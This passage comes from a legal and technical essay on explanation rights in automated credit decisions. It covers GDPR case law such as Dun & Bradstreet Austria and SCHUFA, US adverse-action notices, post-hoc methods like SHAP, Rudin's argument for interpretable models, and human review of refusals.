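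Legal scholars have read the GDPR in a similar way. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) cites several of them, although it rejects post-hoc explanations for disputes like Ana's. Mireille Hildebrandt held that data protection law calls for a justification of the decision rather than an account of how it was produced. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed counterfactuals to help people understand, contest and alter decisions. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) goes further by opposing technical explanations for consumers and arguing for "justifiable" AI, with credit scoring as its example.

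A justification would give Ana the reason card debt is a fair ground for refusing someone a loan. That may well matter more to her than a list of SHAP values. But the lender has to know that its decision was based on card debt before it can defend that ground, so asking for justifications does not solve the problem of faithfulness.

### The ten-euro phone contract

The leading European case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator refused a customer, called CK in the judgment, a contract that would have cost her €10 a month, because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B) had found that she could not afford it.

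CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. D&B challenged the order in court, claiming a trade secret. It had already told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" in reaching her score. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that this was not enough for her to understand the score. The ruling became final, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce it, declined. The city considered that D&B had met its duty, although D&B had told CK nothing more since the ruling. CK then sued in Vienna's Administrative Court.

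That court noticed that the explanation CK received did not match the decision to refuse her, a more serious fault than vagueness. The information D&B had disclosed, including a score, showed her to have very good credit standing, but the profile that led to the refusal classed her as unable to pay €10 a month.

The Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what D&B would have to disclose. It then asked the Court of Justice whether information is "meaningful" only if the person can check that it is accurate. The Vienna court reasoned that without such a check, any company could supply false information and the right would be worthless.

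| What the expert wanted CK to receive | What the Court of Justice held |
|---|---|
| The personal data behind each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex | She must be able to understand which of her data the system used |
| The mathematical formula that produced the score | A complex formula alone is not an adequate explanation, and the GDPR does not necessarily require the full algorithm |
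| The value D&B gave her on each factor | No specific ruling |
| The intervals within which different data earn the same value | No specific ruling |
| For checking: a list of scores under the same rule from the six months before and after hers | If D&B believes that material contains trade secrets or other people's protected data, it must give it to the authority or court, which decides how much she may see |

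### "Actually applied"

On 27 February 2025, the Court interpreted the right by its purpose, which is mainly to let people express their point of view and contest the decision. It also compared translations. The French text, which Ana would read, emphasises the usefulness of the information, the Spanish emphasises its importance, and the English "meaningful" can refer to either its intelligibility or its value. The Court treated these senses as complementary.

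CK was therefore entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that standard. The complexity of D&B's system did not excuse it from this duty. The Court added that, for profiling of this kind, the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far a change in her data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

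This comes close to endorsing the purpose view, but the explanation must also describe the procedure "actually applied", so a clear, useful letter about the wrong procedure would not be enough. The Court applied this condition to D&B, which had to explain how it had arrived at the real profile if that profile differed from the result it had communicated.

The Court did not directly answer whether CK must be able to verify the explanation. Advocate General Richard de la Tour (2024), an independent adviser who proposes an answer before the judges rule, had said yes in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. He wrote that the information must be complete enough for the person to verify its accuracy and to confirm an objective link between the method and the result. His opinion also records the expert's view that such a check would require full details of at least 25 comparable profiles, without anonymisation.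 The Court merged the question with two others and left this requirement out of its answer. It did say that people have a right to check their own personal data, but under a different part of Article 15.

So CK has a right to a true explanation but no stated right to the means of testing it. That second right has not been ruled out, and a later court could reason that people cannot effectively contest a decision if they have to take the explanation on trust. For now, Ana's lender can argue that it owes her only a true explanation.

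A smaller difference between the two texts may matter as much for opaque models. Richard de la Tour wanted the explanation to cover the criteria and their weighting, but the Court's answer does not mention weighting. A lender with an opaque model has trouble establishing the weight of each input, but it can establish a counterfactual by running the model.

The Court also rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied people access to their data when access would compromise a trade secret. An authority or court must instead weigh the interests in each case. The dispute then returned to the Vienna court, which had to decide how much of the expert's list D&B still owed CK.

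Commentators disagree about the hint on counterfactuals. Langenbucher, in *Explainable AI as a Component of Building Trust*, argues that they might suit the ruling. *An Uninterpretable Right* (2025) objects that they do not connect a statistical inference to a legitimate reason. If Ana learns that €2,000 less debt would have changed the outcome, she still does not know why the lender is entitled to treat that amount as decisive. This is correct, but it applies equally to a scorecard, whose points table also records a statistical pattern without justifying it. The objection is therefore a reason not to rely on explanations alone to make a decision legitimate, and it does not favour another kind of explanation over counterfactuals.

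Lawyers who look at real examples also seem to apply the purpose test, and to find current methods inadequate. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed legal experts several kinds of explanation for an automated credit decision, including SHAP values and counterfactual-style examples. The experts found them hard to understand and lacking in information, and the researchers could not say that any one method complied with the GDPR. How well an explanation seemed to comply depended closely on whether it helped people exercise their rights. The study had nine valid questionnaires and six interviews, so it shows how some specialists reason but cannot be used to predict how courts will rule.

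### Principal reasons in US lending

American lenders have worked with a purpose-based standard for much longer. Congress added the duty to state reasons to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976, and the official interpretations of Regulation B let lenders choose how to select the principal reasons. According to Shanklin and colleagues, the interpretations' two sample methods both pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below an average. One uses the average for applicants at or slightly above the passing score, and the other the average for all applicants.

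The choice can change the whole letter. In an invented example, a scorecard has a pass mark of 100 and an applicant scores 70 in total.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average just above the pass mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time in current job | 10 | 22 | 12 | 18 | 8 |
| Missed payments | 20 | 30 | 10 | 26 | 6 |
| Card debt | 15 | 24 | 9 | 30 | 15 |
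| Length of credit history | 25 | 28 | 3 | 35 | 10 |

A notice with two reasons would cite time in the job and missed payments under the first method, and card debt and length of credit history under the second. The two notices share no reasons, yet each is accurate and follows an official example. This is good evidence for the purpose view, because regulators accepted long ago, for models that anyone could work through by hand, that a refusal can have more than one correct list of principal reasons.

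The Wells Fargo researchers' procedure extends this practice to opaque models by using Shapley shares to compare the applicant with an approved reference profile. On a scorecard that only adds points, each share is the applicant's shortfall against the profile on that factor. If the profile earns the average points on every factor, the result matches the official method. When factors interact, the procedure departs from that method and can leave the most consequential factor off the notice.

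Shanklin and colleagues find two purposes for these notices in the legislative history, and both limit how relaxed a lender can be about accuracy. The first is to teach applicants where they fell short, so that they can improve their position or correct a mistake. The second is to deter discrimination, on the theory that lenders who must state their reasons are less likely to act on forbidden ones. An explanation has to be faithful to serve this second purpose. If the real ground for a decision was the applicant's sex, a notice with useful advice about card debt could still educate the applicant, but it would defeat the purpose of deterring discrimination.

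Federal guidance used to say so more plainly. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for Regulation B, stated in a circular that the duty to give accurate reasons applies in full to complex algorithms. A footnote warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must still be able to validate the approximation, which may not be possible for less interpretable models. A second circular in 2023 told lenders not to tick the nearest entry on the sample form if it did not reflect the actual reason.

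Shanklin and colleagues report that the CFPB withdrew both circulars in 2025 as part of a broader withdrawal of guidance. A final rule of April 2026 removed the "effects test" from Regulation B, under which a lending practice could be unlawful because it disadvantaged a protected group, even if the lender did not intend it. The rule kept the notice requirements and the ban on treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic. The official interpretations on accurate reasons still stand. So no federal circular now calls for lenders to validate SHAP results, but lenders that use SHAP must still describe accurately the factors they considered. The notice may now matter more as a safeguard against discrimination, because it was always aimed mainly at intentional discrimination, which Regulation B still prohibits.

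### Scoring methods against the AI Act

The AI Act has no equivalent of the American sample methods. *The Right to an Explanation in Practice* argues that Article 86 leaves many legal questions unanswered and that decisions under the GDPR can help to interpret it. If so, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* would also apply to hiring, education and benefits, but it would not establish which software a deployer should use.

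Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, tried to fill that gap. A legal expert on the team decided which properties each provision requires. For Article 86, an explanation should name all the factors that influenced the output and no others. It should be short, and similar cases should get similar explanations. Resistance to manipulation counts at half weight. The explanation does not have to cover the model's full rationale, which the team makes mandatory only for the technical file. The team expects reasonable coverage in the instructions for deployers.

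The team then rated ten post-hoc methods on each property from 1 to 5. A method's score for Article 86 is the average of its results on faithfulness, robustness and brevity, each rescaled so that 5 becomes 1. SHAP gets 5 on both aspects of faithfulness, 4 on both aspects of robustness and 3 on brevity:

(1.0 + 0.8 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.80

Anchors, the rule-based explanations, come second with 0.68. They are very short but can change from one run to the next. RuleSHAP, which uses SHAP values to build readable rules, scores 0.67. The same formula gives the counterfactual method DiCE 0.67 and LIME 0.40.

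The ranking also depends on the audience. Methods that explain only single decisions, such as LIME and DiCE, are ruled out for the technical file that Article 11 requires, because that file has to describe the whole system. Methods that show only average behaviour are ruled out for Article 86, which concerns individual decisions. Matching methods to audiences is useful even if one doubts the numbers, because it stops a deployer from sending Ana a chart about the average applicant.

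ChatGPT drafted the ratings, and Sovrano and colleagues then revised every one by comparing findings in the literature. They say that the ratings are meaningful only relative to the other methods on the list, and that a high score does not prove legal compliance. The ranking held when they changed the legal weights by up to 0.2, but they did not vary the ratings in that test, even though the ratings are the main source of uncertainty.

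SHAP's top marks for faithfulness are especially hard to accept because even exact Shapley shares can hide the factor whose correction would have helped most. If both marks were 3 instead of 5, SHAP's total would fall to 0.67, just below Anchors. The ranking therefore depends on how faithful SHAP's explanations are, which Ana's lender cannot determine, and a deployer that cited the 0.80 to a judge would be relying on someone else's guess.

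### When the lender picks the explanation

If several accurate explanations exist, somebody has to choose one, and the lender has an interest in the outcome. Bordt and colleagues centre their case on this problem and distinguish cooperative settings from adversarial ones. A company that builds a tool for diagnosing skin cancer and the doctors who use it both want the most informative explanation. A bank that has refused a loan wants an explanation that the applicant cannot use against it.

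The bank does not need to lie. In a standard research dataset of German borrowers, with 20 facts about each, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactuals for every individual under a common type of opaque model. Each correctly describes a change that would have reversed the decision. A lender could send the one about card debt and withhold the one that would have interested a lawyer. Ana's file has 300 entries, so her lender probably has far more to choose from. The best feature of the purpose view is that a counterfactual can be confirmed by running the model, but that does not prevent the lender from choosing selectively.

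The lender can also influence feature attributions in several ways:

- **The method.** For one person in a dataset on income, SHAP gave the first of 12 inputs a large share, while DiCE ranked the ninth highest.
- **The settings.** LIME's results depend on the size of the region it examines and the number of altered copies it generates.
- **The comparison group.** In a constructed example with two groups of people, using one group as SHAP's reference data instead of both moved almost the whole attribution from one input to the other.
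- **The model.** On a medical dataset, two models agreed on 94% of their predictions, but their SHAP values could differ even for a patient about whom they agreed.

In one experiment, SHAP explanations of a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to tell apart from those of the same classifier trained on random labels, so a reader convinced by the first set would have had little reason to doubt the second.

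Bordt and colleagues conclude that a complicated model has no unique true reason for a decision. Defenders of the purpose view could welcome this, since the law can hardly require a lender to find something that does not exist. But the conclusion also weakens their view, because it leaves the lender to choose which reasons to give. Ana can plan or object only if the lender chooses them for her benefit, and the purpose view gives it no motive to do so. People come to trust a human expert's reasons partly by testing them over years of dealings, whereas the lender may write to Ana only once.

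Germany's federal cybersecurity office (BSI) has similar doubts. Its *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in an Adversarial Context* (2025) accepts that explanation methods are useful for research and for improving models, but questions whether they are reliable enough for assessing AI products or protecting consumers.

The best reply is that the lender should choose how to explain its refusals before it knows whom it will refuse. It could write down its method, settings, reference profile, the number of reasons it will give and a rule for choosing among counterfactuals. It could then no longer look for the most convenient answer in each case. Shanklin and colleagues add that every such choice needs a published justification, drawn from the notice's form and purposes and the rules on its content. Their attempt for US notices only partly succeeds, because it supports a choice of reference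 profile but does not settle how to rank factors that interact.

Committing to an explanation method in advance would improve on current practice and cost a lender little. But a lender could still test every method on last year's refusals and commit to the one with the most harmless letters. A regulator could prevent that by choosing the method itself, much as the official interpretations of Regulation B already offer two methods for scorecards. Bauer, Gill and colleagues (2025) propose treating explanations in credit scoring as a public good, which also suggests that lenders should not control them alone.

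The lender would still choose the model. Many models predict repayment about equally well, so a lender could choose one whose explanations look innocent under whatever method the regulator prescribes. Bordt and colleagues doubt that an outside examiner could show that such a choice was improper. They conclude that anyone absolutely unwilling to leave deployers that discretion must forbid opaque models and favour interpretable or otherwise constrained ones.

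## The view that opaque models should be kept out of high-stakes decisions

If Ana's lender used a model that people could read, it would not need a separate method to infer the reasons for a decision, and it could less easily pick convenient ones. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argued that lenders, courts and hospitals should switch to such models. An interpretable model provides its own explanation, which is faithful because it comes from the same calculation as the decision. Rudin also thinks they would usually lose little accuracy by switching where the data consist of well-defined facts, such as income or past arrests.

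### Must a post-hoc explanation sometimes be wrong?

Rudin's central argument is that if a lender needs an opaque model, any simpler model built to explain it must sometimes be wrong about it. If the two always agreed, the lender could make its decisions with the simpler model alone. An explanation that agrees with the opaque model 90% of the time is wrong about one applicant in ten, and Rudin concludes that nobody can then trust the explanation or the model it explains.

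This argument holds for the stand-in models it describes, but it understates their problem, because a stand-in can match a model's outputs and still give a false explanation of them. Rudin's example is a model that predicts reoffending from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in the American data, so a stand-in that used race could closely match the model's predictions. The explanation given to a defendant would then be that the model predicted an arrest "because you are black", although the model never used race.

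But Rudin's claim that "explanations must be wrong" is too strong, because an explanation can be true without being able to replace the model. For example, "With €2,000 less card debt, we would have accepted you" can be a true statement about the opaque model. Exact Shapley values are also true answers to a narrow question.

Rudin's complaint about what explanations leave out supports her conclusion better than the claim that all explanations of opaque models are false. She shows a photograph of a dog with two maps of the areas that an image classifier relied on, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The maps look almost the same, so even if they are accurate about which areas the network used, they give no reason to prefer one label to the other. Similarly, a true statement about card debt can leave out the missed payment. Anyone who has an interpretable model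 can work out every such statement, so the lender's choice of what to mention matters much less.

### Reading the reasons off a scorecard

Suppose Ana's lender replaced its two thousand trees with this invented scorecard and approved anyone with at least 55 points out of 100.

| Factor | Points | Ana's file | Her points | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years in work | Under 2: 0; 2–9: 10; 10 or more: 20 | 15 years | 20 | 0 |
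| Card debt | Over €3,000: 5; €1,001–€3,000: 15; €1,000 or less: 25 | €5,000 | 5 | 20 |
| Missed payments in two years | Two or more: 0; one: 10; none: 35 | One | 10 | 25 |
| Loan repayment as a share of income | Over 20%: 0; 10–20%: 10; under 10%: 20 | 11% | 10 | 10 |

Ana scores 20 + 5 + 10 + 10 = 45 and misses the pass mark by 10. The reasons she fell short, in order of points lost, are the missed payment (25), the card debt (20) and the size of the repayment (10). An employee can check the score and the reasons by hand.

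The table also shows every way Ana could be approved. If she pays €2,000 off her card, she gains 10 points and just passes. She also passes if she borrows a little less, so that the repayment falls below 10% of her income. If the lender removes the missed payment, which belongs to the other Moreau, her score rises to 70, so she has grounds to demand a reversal now. A letter that mentioned only card debt would have been true, but she would have spent months paying down the debt because of someone else's missed payment.

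The order of the reasons still depends on the comparison the lender chooses, but that matters little if Ana can see the table. If she can't, she still has to trust the letter. Rudin's term "black box" covers secret models as well as complicated ones, and she thinks COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in American bail and parole decisions, would count as interpretable if its owner published it. The GDPR does not necessarily entitle Ana to the full algorithm, so a rule requiring interpretable models would need to be paired with a disclosure rule.

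Models with fewer inputs also leave less room for clerical mistakes. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, and Rudin points out that if clerks mistype 1% of entries, more than half of all files will contain an error. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one is about 73% for 130 entries (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), 95% for the 300 entries in Ana's present file, and 4% for the four in the scorecard.

Software can learn such models from past cases. In Rudin's formulation, it searches for the model that minimises

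(share of past cases misclassified) + λ × (number of terms in the model)

If λ is 0.01, the software adds a term only when it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. Finding the best model is a hard computational problem, but a program called CORELS solved it in under a minute for data on defendants in Broward County, Florida. The resulting list of rules predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. Rudin reports that the list is about as accurate as COMPAS. The list also treats young men more harshly than young women, which anyone who reads it can see and object to.

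### Curves instead of points

Points tables are crude. On Ana's scorecard, one euro of debt above €3,000 costs 10 points, and the next €10,000 costs nothing. A generalised additive model replaces each row with a curve learned from the data:

log-odds of default = b + f₁(card debt) + f₂(years in work) + f₃(missed payments) + …

Each curve can take whatever shape fits the data, but it depends on only one input, so the lender can print it as a graph. Suppose the card-debt curve is at 0.9 for €5,000 and at 0.4 for €3,000. Paying off €2,000 then lowers the log-odds of default by 0.5, which divides the odds by about 1.65, whatever else is in the file. The reasons Ana gets are therefore as exact as those from the scorecard.

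Graphs like these also let experts spot mistakes. In 2015 the computer scientist Rich Caruana and colleagues described an additive model in which asthma appeared to lower a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. Doctors could explain the pattern, because hospitals sent asthma patients straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have endangered those patients.

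A curve for a single input cannot represent factors that matter only in combination, such as a short credit history together with high use of the credit limit. Developers can add a term for a pair of inputs and print it as a coloured grid. This brings back the dispute over which of the two factors is the principal reason, although a reader can see where the dispute comes from. The number of terms is a bigger obstacle, because a model with Ana's 300 inputs could have 300 curves and up to 44,850 grids, more than anyone would read. An additive model stays interpretable only if someone limits the number of terms.

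### Two rulings on models that rewrite their own rules

Courts have accepted part of this view for decisions by public authorities. In June 2018 France's Constitutional Council considered a law that let administrative authorities make individual decisions by algorithm alone (decision 2018-765 DC). The challengers objected that a self-learning algorithm could revise its own rules, so the authority would not know which rules had produced its decisions.

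The Council upheld the law with conditions. An authority may not decide by an algorithm alone if it cannot disclose how the algorithm works without revealing a protected secret. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, by contrast, a trade secret could reduce what the customer saw but did not stop the company from scoring her. The Council also requires the authority to "master the algorithm process and its developments" (Marolleau's 2018 translation), so that it can explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how it handled the case. The Council therefore concluded that an algorithm cannot be the sole basis for a decision if it can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval.

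This ruling binds a benefits office in Lyon but not Ana's private lender. Even if it did apply to the lender, the express ban would not cover its model, because the model's trees stay fixed between updates. But the duty to explain in detail also applies to fixed models, and an authority would struggle to meet it with a model of two thousand trees.

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) reached a similar result in *Ligue des droits humains* in June 2022. Under an EU directive, national police units screen air passengers' booking data against "pre-determined criteria" for signs of terrorism or serious crime. A typical set might pick out people who fly a known drug route on a last-minute ticket bought with cash. In 2018 and 2019, five out of six people whom the automated screening identified were false matches, according to *Transparency and Human Oversight of Automated Decisions in the Case Law*,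 a speech by one of the Court's judges (Biltgen, 2024).

The Court gave two grounds for excluding self-learning systems. First, criteria are not "pre-determined" if a system can change them, or their weighting, without human intervention or review. Second, because such technology is opaque, it might be impossible to understand why a program flagged a passenger. That could make the required human check of each match pointless and deprive the passenger of an effective remedy in court.

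The ruling's scope is disputed. Janneke Gerards, in Verfassungsblog's *Machine learning and profiling in the PNR system* (2023), finds the passage ambiguous and thinks it may permit machine learning under very strict conditions. A second commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) also calls the exact scope debatable. The ruling's first ground depends on a word in one directive, so it does not apply to lending. The second could apply, since a fixed opaque model may leave a refusal just as inexplicable as a self-learning one. But the Court did not extend it that way in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, where it never questioned the company's right to use a complex score.

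Gerards also doubts the Court's apparent preference for criteria that officials draw from their own experience. People stereotype too, and their criteria would not obviously produce fewer false matches. Rudin's proposal partly avoids this criticism because her models derive their criteria from data, but the data may contain the same stereotypes.

### Does the GDPR already require a readable model?

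Article 25 of the GDPR requires organisations to build data protection into their systems, both when they choose how to process data and while they process it. Loredan, in *The Legal Architecture of Explainability-by-Design*, argues that this includes explainability. Article 25 requires measures that protect people's rights, she reasons, and the right to an explanation is one of those rights, so a system must be able to produce explanations from the start. A lender that bought a model without considering this could not later plead that an explanation was technically impossible.

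Loredan does not conclude that lenders must use interpretable models. Her sample explanations rely on feature attribution and counterfactuals. She leaves open what should happen when a system cannot be explained, but quotes another lawyer, Rossetti, who wondered whether the organisation would then have to simplify the processing or even stop it.

Article 25 supports Rudin's position only if explanations of unknown accuracy are not an "appropriate" measure. A court might accept that, but Article 25 also requires organisations to take account of cost, risk and the state of the art, so a court is unlikely to read it as an outright ban. A narrower reading is easier to defend. If a scorecard would predict repayment as well as the two thousand trees, it would protect Ana's right at little cost, and the lender would need a good reason not to use it.

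### Bans, duties to justify and barred uses

Rudin's own proposals follow the same logic. Under the first, nobody could deploy an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performed equally well. Under the second, which is weaker, organisations that introduced opaque models would have to report how accurate interpretable ones were on the same task. They would therefore have to try building an interpretable model, and others could judge whether any gain in accuracy justified the opacity.

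Europe's banking supervisor has adopted a duty of this kind to protect the soundness of banks. In July 2025 the European Central Bank (2025) published a revised guide to the internal models banks use to calculate how much capital they need, clarifying how banks may use machine learning. According to Management Solutions' *Updates to the supervisory guides on internal models (EGIM, EGAM and EGMA)* (2026), a bank's validation staff must challenge whether a model's complexity is justified, and the bank must assess its explanation tools at least once a year. The ECB kept these expectations when it updated the guide in June 2026. The guide gives refused applicants no rights, but it shows that a supervisor can ask a lender to justify a model's complexity.

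Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe's GDPR*, goes further and wants to limit fully automated decisions to interpretable models. Unlike Rudin, he accepts that complex models tend to be more accurate. He would use them to support human decision-makers, for example by showing them how they had decided similar cases. He also wants to ban full automation, even with interpretable models, when the decision depends on predicting what a person will choose to do. One of his examples is predicting whether an applicant will default on a car loan, so he would not let even the scorecard refuse Ana by itself.

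The AI Act already contains a ban of this kind. Since February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited using AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. The ban applies even if people can understand how the system works.

These rules would affect Ana's lender very differently.

| Rule, if it applied to the lender | Could the lender keep its two thousand trees? |
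|---|---|
| No self-revising model as the sole basis of a decision (France, public authorities) | Yes, if the trees change only in updates that it has approved |
| Only interpretable models in fully automated decisions (Douglas) | Only if a person takes the decision |
| No opaque model where an interpretable one performs equally well (Rudin) | Only if no interpretable model predicts as well |
| A duty to report the accuracy of interpretable models (Rudin) | Yes, once it has made and reported the comparison |
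| No full automation where the decision turns on a person's future choices (Douglas) | Only to support a person's decision, and the same goes for a scorecard |

### Hidden inputs, missing thresholds and free text

A readable model can rest on inputs that nobody understands. For example, the scorecard might give 40 points for a credit bureau score above 600, when the bureau calculates that score with an opaque model. Ana could check the addition, but the real reason for her refusal would be a number that nobody could explain to her. Supporters can reply that the rule should also cover the models that produce the inputs, much as the *SCHUFA* judgment extended Article 22 to credit bureaus. Rudin's case for interpretable models already assumes meaningful inputs. A rule could require every input to be a fact that the affected person could recognise and check, though lenders would then lose some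 effective predictors that mean little to anyone.

The limits of "interpretable" are harder to define. Rudin herself says that the term can have no single definition because it depends on the field, and she describes a spectrum from models that people fully understand to models with only light constraints. A legislator would have to draw a line somewhere between a model with four rows, which is clearly readable, and one with 300 curves, which is not. Counting terms is a poor way to draw it. A decision tree with 64 end points looks complicated, but if it is six levels deep, each applicant's result depends on at most six conditions.

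A regulator could instead set a practical test, such as whether a trained employee can reproduce a score by hand and state what each input contributed. Borderline cases would remain, but they are a bigger problem for a ban than for a duty to justify using an opaque model. A regulator enforcing a ban must classify every model as readable or opaque. Under a duty to justify, a lender must show that its opaque model beats a readable one, and that comparison requires only one clearly readable model, such as a short scorecard.

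Text and images are the most serious difficulty for this view. In *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, Leonelli (2026) shares Rudin's objections to post-hoc methods but writes that "one cannot replace an LLM [large language model] with a decision tree." He proposes combining a language model with a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables linked by stated probabilities. For a benefit claim, the language model would read the claimant's documents and extract facts such as employment status, income, residency and contribution record. The network would then use those facts to assess eligibility. If the facts contradicted one another, the network would prompt the language model to check the documents again. Experts would specify the network in advance, and a claimant could challenge a particular link in it.

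The language model would still be opaque, but its mistakes would be ones the claimant could catch. Someone whose job ended in March can see that the system has recorded her as employed, and can send in the letter of dismissal. That is a real improvement over a refusal that comes straight from a language model with a fluent argument attached. So far, though, the system is only a design with a worked scenario. Leonelli lists unsolved problems, including how to translate ordinary language reliably into the network's variables and when to stop the exchange between the two parts.

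Dividing the work also helps only where documents can be reduced to a list of facts. That is often possible with a benefit claim, but it may not be with a job application if the employer wants to judge how well someone writes, and it usually isn't with an X-ray. Rudin thinks developers can build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy, but she concedes that interpretability is much harder to define for images and that too broad a mandate could discourage useful work. The case for excluding opaque models is therefore much stronger for Ana's loan than for a scan.

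## The view that human review and appeal should be the main safeguard

The lender would also have refused Ana under the four-row scorecard, which took away 25 points for the other Moreau's missed payment. She could have spotted the mistake in the table, but someone at the lender would still have had to correct it. Supporters of human review point to this need, because even a perfect explanation of the refusal would not get Ana the €9,000 she applied for to replace a car. They think the law should above all guarantee her a person who can look at her case and change the result.

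This would also avoid much of the trouble with faithfulness. A reviewer can set the refusal aside and decide the application again from the file (*de novo*), as some tribunals do when they rehear a case. She doesn't need to know how the model used its 300 inputs, which nobody does, because she isn't looking for its mistake. Her letter gives the reasons for her own decision, so the lender needs no post-hoc method to find them, however opaque the first decision was.

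A reviewer might misreport her reasons, as people often do, but Ana can still check and contest what the reviewer writes. Suppose the reviewer writes that Ana would have €310 a month left after rent, card repayments and the new instalment, and that the lender requires €400. If Ana shows that the rent figure is out of date and that she would have €430, the stated ground no longer holds, and the lender has to approve the loan or find another ground it is willing to defend. A reviewer who disliked Ana's accent could still apply the €400 rule strictly to her and leniently to others, so written reasons limit prejudice without removing it.

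The argument works only if the reviewer ignores the model's score. If she writes that the payslips look fine but the score worries her, her decision still depends on the opaque model. Lenders will resist excluding the score, since they buy such models expecting them to predict repayment better than their staff can. For everyone who asks for review, the lender loses whatever accuracy the model adds and pays for the reviewer's time. The lender can afford this if few people ask. If it refuses 10,000 applicants a year, 500 of them ask for a review and each review takes an hour, the work takes one employee about fourteen weeks.

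### What a proper review would involve

Ana's review would begin with the notice of refusal that the Consumer Credit Directive already requires. *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) describes in some detail what should follow. It is draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), until recently the UK's data protection regulator. It does not bind a French lender, but its steps suit her case.

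The lender would send the refusal with information about this particular decision. The draft suggests that a loan applicant might need to know which data the system processed, what period they covered, what the system decided and which risk factors it identified. Ana would also ask for a copy of her data, and would find in it a missed payment at an address she had left a year before the payment was due.

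She then needs a chance to answer. She sends the document that ended her old tenancy and adds that she has since had a pay rise, which the online form did not cover. Under the draft, the right to make representations includes providing this kind of additional information.

The reviewer must have the authority to approve the loan, and she must see the original data and consider Ana's evidence alongside them. The draft calls for reviewers to be trained in the system's limits and its risks of bias. It sets no minimum time, but two minutes is too short for such a review.

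Her letter should say what she concluded about the missed payment and how she reached the final result. The lender should also keep a record of the review. In a comment on the Colorado rules, published by Contestability, Thornhill asks for records made at the time of the review that show what the reviewer actually considered. Such records would reveal if an employee had upheld sixty refusals in an hour.

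The draft, like the GDPR, gives the organisation one month to act on a request, and two more if the request is complex. Even one month is a long wait for someone who needs a car to get to work.

### When an employee signs what the model decided

If having an employee click "confirm" under each refusal counted as a human decision, a lender could avoid Article 22 of the GDPR that way. The CJEU's *SCHUFA* judgment (*OQ v Land Hessen*, 2023) concerned a related way of avoiding it. A lender had refused OQ a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and erase entries she considered false. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

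If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, OQ could not have got an explanation from anyone. The bureau would not have had to explain its scoring logic to her, and banks generally don't have the information needed to do so. The Court closed this gap by treating the score itself as the decision, relying on the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases. It also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so a company can break it even if nobody invokes it.

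The judgment only partly supports making human review the main safeguard. A national law that authorises automated decisions must provide for human intervention and a right to challenge the result. Even with that right, the law must also require sound statistical methods and measures to correct inaccurate data.

The Court also did not say how much an employee must do before a decision counts as human. Its case concerned a score that one company passed to another, and it stressed that three parties were involved. Ana's lender runs the model itself. If the lender added an employee to confirm the model's output, a court would have to decide whether that employee had a real part in the decision. On that question, regulators' guidance matters more than the Court's ruling.

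According to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, European data protection authorities wrote in 2017 that human involvement must be meaningful and "not a token review". The Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published fuller guidance in July 2025. The guidance requires assessors to consider all relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. An employee who saw only the facts the model had already processed would not meet this standard, however long she spent reviewing them.

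The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), another part of the same draft, applies its criteria to each decision separately, so checking one refusal in fifty leaves the other forty-nine solely automated. Typing in the data or designing the system does not count as involvement. The person must be involved before the decision takes effect, while they can still change it. In one of the ICO's examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and the decision to issue a warning counts as human because an HR manager reviews the data first. In another, a bank's software sets credit limits, and these do not count as human decisions because a person looks at a case only if the customer objects.

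Under the draft, someone involved in the original decision should understand the system's "logic, outputs, limitations, and risks". The list for a reviewer who comes in afterwards is the same except that it omits "logic". The omission matters for opaque models, though it may be an accident of drafting. Read literally, the draft would mean that nobody can be meaningfully involved in a decision that rests on two thousand decision trees, but that a later reviewer could still review it, which fits the case for having reviewers decide afresh.

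The same line creates an awkward incentive to involve an employee meaningfully from the start, because the decision then falls outside Article 22 and the person affected loses that article's right to human intervention. But that employee may be the one who makes the mistake. Ana would still have a right to a review under the Consumer Credit Directive, but a job applicant has no equivalent second law. If appeal is to be the main safeguard, it should cover human decisions as well.

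### The Uber drivers

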